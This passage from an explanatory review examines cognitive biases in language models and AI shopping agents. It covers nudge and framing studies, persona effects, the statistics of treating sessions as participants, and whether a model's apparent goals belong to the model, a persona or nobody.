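| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

In Cherep and colleagues' study, nudges on ordinary pairs shifted eight of the 17 models more than they shifted people, and nine less. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure. The very large nudge effects come from pairs with the same rating and price, which people didn't see.

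The logistic formula predicts the rise across each row for a chooser that responds to outcomes. The added line has more influence when the products are equal, because there is no difference in rating or price to outweigh it. In ordinary pairs, ratings affected the choices of GPT-5 and o3 far more than nudges did, adding 62 and 78 points, respectively, to the better-rated product.

However, the agents didn't seem to weigh how much better a product was. In a follow-up with six models, even doubling the price had only a modest effect on how often they chose the cheaper product. Small differences could produce strong preferences, so Cherep and colleagues suggest that the agents follow simple rules, such as choosing the product with the higher rating, or the cheaper one if the ratings are equal. Having more money at stake wouldn't improve such an agent's decisions.

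Some of the added lines also gave a good reason to choose the product. The most effective one named it as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, and the next was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". An agent with no other information about its user could sensibly follow either. Telling the agent what the user wanted was by far the most effective remedy. The effect of expert recommendations almost vanished when the prompt said that the user didn't trust them, and the agents followed them nearly every time when it said that the user valued them highly.

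Newer models are still easy to steer. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) ran 3,600 simulated grocery trips with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. Each agent chose one product in each of six categories. In some trips the shop had already selected a target product, and in others it indicated that other shoppers preferred that product. Without a nudge, agents chose the target product about half the time, by design.

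| Nudge | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Preferred by other shoppers | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning made agents less likely to accept the preselected product but slightly more likely to follow other shoppers. The effects differed widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is no more than chance. GPT-5.4-mini followed other shoppers 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it.

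Halimeh and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps an agent override an automatic default but also makes it attend more to social information. That information may be relevant, since other shoppers might know which product is better, whereas a preselected box is usually weak evidence of quality. Following either nudge had no obvious downside for the agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would protect a user from an expensive recommendation.

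Product order is a less defensible influence. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that a product's position on the page strongly affects what agents choose, and that this effect differs between models and can change when a company upgrades its model. An agent that has used a shop successfully for months may therefore start choosing differently after an update, even if the shop and the user's wishes stay the same.

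### Different answers for different biases

In people, anchoring persists despite high stakes and expertise, which is a strong precedent for models. Stakes worth a month's income didn't weaken the effect, and legal professionals were swayed by numbers they had rolled themselves on dice. No comparable test has varied how much a model loses by following a meaningless anchor. The closest is the basket game, in which models followed random suggestions more than people did and earned less.

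Expertise reduces framing effects only when it supplies what the listener would otherwise infer from the wording. The effect of high stakes is less clear, because the standard problem has no correct answer to reward. The shopping experiments don't help much here. Cherep and colleagues added some lines labelled "negative framing", but one of them, "There is a newer version of this product available", adds a new fact instead of rewording an old one. A better test would have an agent act on a problem worded as either "200 saved" or "400 die", with consequences for the rest of its task.

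Loss aversion depends more on the setting. Golfers seem to remain slightly loss averse even under great pressure. Card dealers trade as if they had no loss aversion, and beginners can come to trade the same way after a few forced exchanges. The language models in Horowitz and Plonsky's study accepted a gamble with rare, heavy losses, but they were basing their choices on the latest result, so those choices aren't evidence of how they weigh losses against gains.

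Direct experience of the products seems to protect people from the decoy effect, but a shopping agent that reads a page as text and figures has no such experience. Bösch (2025), cited by Halimeh and colleagues, found that the effect also occurs in agents that operate websites. Telling the agent how much its user values price and quality might reduce the effect, since that would settle the trade-off between them, which the decoy otherwise influences.

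## Whether a model's biases resemble one person or a crowd

The number of safe choices in the disease problem doesn't show whether any chooser has a settled preference. If 70 out of 100 people choose the safe programme, it may be that those 70 would always choose it and the other 30 never would, or that all 100 are alike and each chooses it with a probability of 0.7. One language model answering in 100 separate sessions could also produce 70 safe choices.

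Asking everyone the same question twice would help. In the first group, nobody changes their answer. In the second, the chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so about 42 of the 100 people change. More generally, the share who change is

2m(1 − m) − 2V,

where m is the average probability of playing safe and V is the variance of that probability between choosers. V is 0.21 in the first group, which gives a share of 0, and 0 in the second, which gives 0.42. If half the people played safe 90% of the time and the other half 50%, V would be 0.04 and 34% would change. In practice, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more settled than they are.

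### The same people under both wordings

The classic framing experiment compared different groups, so it reveals little about any one person. In the pooled human data, 63% of people chose the safe option under gain wording and 41% did under loss wording. This gap could arise if 22% of people switched from the safe option to the gamble under loss wording and everyone else was consistent. It could also arise if 96% of people switched, 59% in that direction and 37% in the other.

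LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 292 Princeton students both versions of the disease problem. About 50 minutes of other tasks separated the two, and the programmes had different names each time. Most students (72%) chose the same programme in both versions. About 21% switched in the expected direction and 7% in the opposite direction, so the share choosing the sure programme differed by about 14 points between the versions.

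The gap between the two versions was larger on the students' first answers than overall. Only 25% of those who saw the gain version first took the gamble, compared with 57% of those who saw the loss version first, a gap of 32 points. The overall gap was 14 points, and half the students started with each version, which implies a gap of about −4 points on second answers. The first wording seems to have shaped many students' choices, which they then carried over to the second version.

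Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were more consistent than the others (79% compared with 65%), but the first wording influenced both groups equally. So a person can be consistent without having had a preference before the first question.

The students also voted twice in an invented election, with a different candidate representing the status quo each time, and 38% switched candidates. If some people were generally prone to switching, more students should have switched on both problems than the roughly 11% expected by chance, but 9% did. Two problems are too few to rule out a general tendency, but these results give no sign of one.

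### Counting sessions as participants

In many experiments on models, each new session counts as a separate participant. For example, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on framing across model families, uses a new session for every trial, with no memory of earlier trials and no hidden instructions.

These sessions can't influence one another, but they all sample the same model. Lin (2025) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that counting them as different people makes the results look more precise than they are.

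How much this matters depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. If a model chooses the safe option in 70% of 1,000 sessions with one prompt, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for that model and that prompt. But the researcher may want to know how the model answers problems of this kind. If the share of safe choices typically varies by 10 points between versions of the prompt, 1,000 sessions spread over five versions give a margin of at least 9 points. The researcher would need to write more versions to reduce it much, because running more sessions with the same five would barely help.

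*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends generalising from a varied set of questions. It also advises researchers who study only a few models to treat comparisons between them as descriptions of those models alone.

A very low sampling temperature can also make a model that would otherwise choose the safe option 70% of the time look like a person with a settled preference.

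### A new person in every session

Another view is that one model can simulate many people. Argyle and colleagues (2023) express this in the title of their paper on simulating human samples, *Out of One, Many*. This fits the role-play account, because a model that has learned from millions of writers could continue a prompt as any of them. Each session might then simulate a different person with a settled attitude to risk.

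To test this, researchers would have to repeat a question both within and between sessions. The table shows how often two answers should agree if 70% of all choices are safe, except in the first row, where the settled chooser always makes the safe choice.

| What the model resembles | Asked twice in one session | Asked in two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One person who always plays safe | 100% | 100% |
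| One person who plays safe 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| A different, settled person in each session | 100% | 58% |

Most experiments measure only agreement between sessions, which cannot distinguish the last two rows. Agreement within a session is also hard to interpret, because the model's first answer becomes part of the text it continues. Lin notes that the model's later answers may then match the first just because answers in a coherent conversation are usually consistent.

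Researchers could get around this by asking about different risks in the same session. People who avoid one kind of gamble may be more likely to avoid certain others. If a model's answers within a session were related in the same way, they would seem to come from a single character. The model would just be repeating itself if its first answer affected only its answers to nearly identical questions.

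The crowd view also suggests another explanation of framing effects, that gain wording might make the model answer as a cautious person and loss wording as a risk-taker. Each simulated person could be consistent even though the model's answers differ. Asking about both wordings in one conversation would test this, because the same simulated person should then answer both.

Few studies show a model both versions of a question in the same conversation. Zhang and colleagues sent each version of their advice questions separately, so their results can't show whether a model would contradict itself within a conversation. Bini and colleagues put both versions of their money choice in one prompt, and three of the four models contradicted themselves. This is evidence against the idea that the wording merely selects one consistent person per session. However, they told the models to treat the choices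 separately, which may have discouraged consistency.

### Too little variety

If a model resembled a crowd, its answers should vary about as much as people's do. Lin describes experiments by Aher and colleagues (2023), who used models to simulate participants in well-known studies. The simulated participants behaved much like people in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. They also reproduced results from Milgram's obedience experiments. But they did not reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the tendency for the average of many people's guesses to be more accurate than most of the individual guesses.

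That effect depends on people making different mistakes. If all guesses share an error b and their individual errors have a spread of s, the average of n guesses typically misses by

√(b² + s²/n).

One model's simulated participants draw on the same knowledge, so they tend to share their errors, and averaging their guesses doesn't remove shared errors. If guesses have an individual spread of 20 and no shared error, the average of 100 guesses misses by about 2. If the spread is only 5 but all the guesses share an error of 15, the average misses by about 15, which is hardly better than a single guess.

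Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found a similar lack of variety in opinion surveys. ChatGPT reproduced average political attitudes, but its answers varied less than people's. Some relationships between a person's characteristics and their opinions also ran in the opposite direction from those in the human data.

Low variety in a model's answers can also exaggerate a bias measured by Cohen's d. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a shift of 0.3 points gives a d of 0.2, which is small. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same shift gives a d of 1, which is large. Comparing d between models and people can therefore be misleading when the answers are ratings.

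### What a persona changes

Researchers often try to make a model's answers more varied by describing a different person in each prompt. This sometimes has little effect, as with Wang and Redelmeier's 500 simulated clinicians.

In other cases, a persona changes a model's choices a lot. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the disease problem and on invented problems outside medicine. When the prompt didn't name the framing effect, the model chose the sure option nearly every time under both wordings. When the prompt named it, the model did so 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. The gap was larger on the invented problems, at 79 percentage points.

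When the prompt named the framing effect, adding a persona reversed the effect, with a gap of −46 points on the invented problems. When the prompt didn't name it, the persona lowered the share of sure choices from nearly 100% to about 50% under both wordings. Each subject area had only one pair of scenarios, so the exact sizes of these effects may not generalise. Still, the same model showed no framing effect, a strong human-like effect or the opposite effect, depending on the instructions around the problem.

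This makes it hard to attribute a framing effect to the model itself. One explanation the paper considers is that the model has learned how framing experiments are supposed to turn out, and that naming the effect prompts it to produce the expected result. Giving the effect a false name would help test this, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

### Predicting people in conversation

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether models could simulate particular people. Their 1,648 participants first chatted with a bot and then faced one of six choice problems. In the chat, some answered simple questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare artists whose fees and ratings depended on those of earlier artists, and remember the details. The second group reported much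 more mental effort.

The models then predicted each participant's choice from the conversation and details such as the person's age and sex. One prompt told the model only that it was a participant in a study. Another told it to answer naturally as a human would, and a third told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases".

The table gives results for GPT-4.1 on two problems. One was a version of the disease problem. The other offered a choice between public transport and a car, with or without a message about the environment. The effect size is Cohen's h,

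h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing an option under each wording. The pooled human framing gap gives an h of 0.44.

| Chooser | Disease, simple chat | Disease, hard chat | Transport, simple chat | Transport, hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 as a participant | 1.77 | 2.45 | 2.22 | 1.98 |
| GPT-4.1 answering naturally | 1.25 | 2.30 | 2.09 | 1.82 |
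| GPT-4.1 told to be biased | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

When GPT-4.1 wasn't told to be biased, it greatly exaggerated both effects. An h of 2.45 is equivalent to 97% of simulated participants choosing an option under one wording and 3% under the other. Telling GPT-4.1 to be biased made these two effects smaller and closer to people's. But the instruction also produced strong biases on two problems where people showed none.

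Pilli and Nallur conclude that the models struggled to reproduce the influence of mental effort unless the prompt mentioned biases. This is true of the transport problem, where the effect grew only with the third prompt. On the disease problem, however, the harder conversation significantly increased GPT-4.1's framing effect with the first two prompts but not the third.

Their overall evidence is a rank correlation across the six problems, which compares how much the harder conversation changed each bias in people and in the model. For GPT-4.1, it was 0.77 with the third prompt (p = 0.07) and 0.60 with each of the other two. The 0.77 is the highest of 21 correlations, from seven models and three prompts. In 21 tests, chance alone would produce one or two results with a p-value that low. The only other one was −0.77, for GPT-5 with the first prompt, meaning that the harder conversation changed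 the model's biases in nearly the opposite order from the order in people.

The predictions for individuals were not very specific to them either. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the choices of 60% of people on the disease problem, and including the conversation didn't help. On the transport problem, the conversation raised its accuracy from 47% to 63%. But when Pilli and Nallur replaced people's answers with random text, accuracy hardly changed overall. The model seems to have used the structure of the conversation, rather than the person's answers, to predict how someone in that situation would choose.

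A few yes-or-no answers about music reveal little about anyone's attitude to risk, so this was a hard test. Pilli and Nallur also describe work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed people in detail, built simulations of them from the interviews, and predicted their answers to surveys and experiments much more successfully. A model may be able to simulate a particular person if it has enough information about them. The preferences in its answers would then come from the interview, so they would be poor evidence of the model's own preferences.

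### When the user is biased

A real conversation can also contain the user's biases. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether the user's biases affect the model's. They took scenarios for nine biases from the Malberg test set and ran each scenario with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message showing one of the nine biases. The eight models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

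A biased message raised the average bias score in six of the eight models, but only by 0.02 to 0.05 from starting scores of about 0.34 to 0.44. The user's bias was mostly not responsible for this increase, since a neutral message alone raised the score in seven models, by up to 0.09. Making the message biased instead of neutral lowered the score in six models, though in one of these the change could easily have been chance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a neutral message lowered the score, and making the message biased raised it slightly.

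A user's message that showed one bias, such as anchoring, was no more likely to increase that bias in the models than to increase another. The clearest increase was in the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, which rose after messages showing any of the nine biases.

These scores are unsigned, so they also rise when a model becomes more erratic. An extra message might have made the models less consistent without making them more human-like. Even so, a score from an isolated prompt may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

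### Stability of a bias profile

A person's test results tend to stay similar over time. On one well-established personality questionnaire, the correlation between scores eight weeks apart is 0.76 to 0.84. Lin describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo answered personality questionnaires every two weeks for about four months, with one version change during that time. Its scores were also stable, but prompts that assigned it a different personality could shift them.

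Stability over time means less for a model than for a person. A person who gives the same answers two months later does so despite new experiences and different moods. A model with unchanged parameters assigns the same probabilities to possible answers whenever it receives the same prompt, so its average answers are bound to be stable. A more demanding test would vary the wording, topic and persona, and include new versions of the model.

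A stable profile could also be an average that doesn't reflect any single character. A party's share of support, for example, can stay the same for years while individual voters change their minds in both directions. To show that a profile belongs to a character, researchers would need to find that one answer in a conversation helps predict the others.

To test whether a model's biases resemble those of one person or a crowd, researchers could ask it an anchoring question and a framing question in the same conversation, or use the same detailed persona for both. Matching answers from separate sessions of the same prompt wouldn't work. Nothing links session 12 of an anchoring test to session 12 of a framing test, so any correlation between them would be due to chance. The bias vectors described earlier compare whole models, so they can show whether two models have similar averages but not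 whether either has a coherent character.

Lin reports that models' answers to personality questionnaires don't group together as people's do, and that some models agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". This is a reason for caution about treating a model's biases as those of one person. But the Princeton students' results on two framing problems suggest that people may not have a coherent profile of decision biases either, so the lack of one in a model would not by itself show that the model lacks goals.

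### Who would have the goal

If a model favours the same outcome across personas, wordings and conversations, it is natural to conclude that the goal belongs to the trained model. Framing effects are unlikely to reflect such a goal, at least in gpt-oss-120B, where a persona was enough to reverse them.

If a preference changes with the persona but lasts throughout a conversation, the goal behind it would belong to the persona. The same model could then pursue opposite goals in two simultaneous conversations. A persona's goal might disappear when the conversation ends, but it could still guide everything the model does during a long task.

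A preference that appears only in pooled answers may belong to nobody. Suppose three simulated people rank three outcomes as follows:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Three people can each have consistent preferences even when the group's are circular, with two preferring A to B, two preferring B to C, and two preferring C to A. Circular preferences in a model's pooled answers therefore don't prove that any session was inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues found orderly rankings by combining repeated answers from separate trials, but this doesn't show that the model would follow those rankings within any one session.

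A model acts in individual sessions, so researchers should look for a goal within each session. They could give a model a long task with several unrelated opportunities to bring about the same outcome, and run it many times. If the model took each opportunity in half of the runs, it would look indifferent on average. But if it took nearly every opportunity in some runs and almost none in others, it would be playing characters with opposite goals, which the average would not show.
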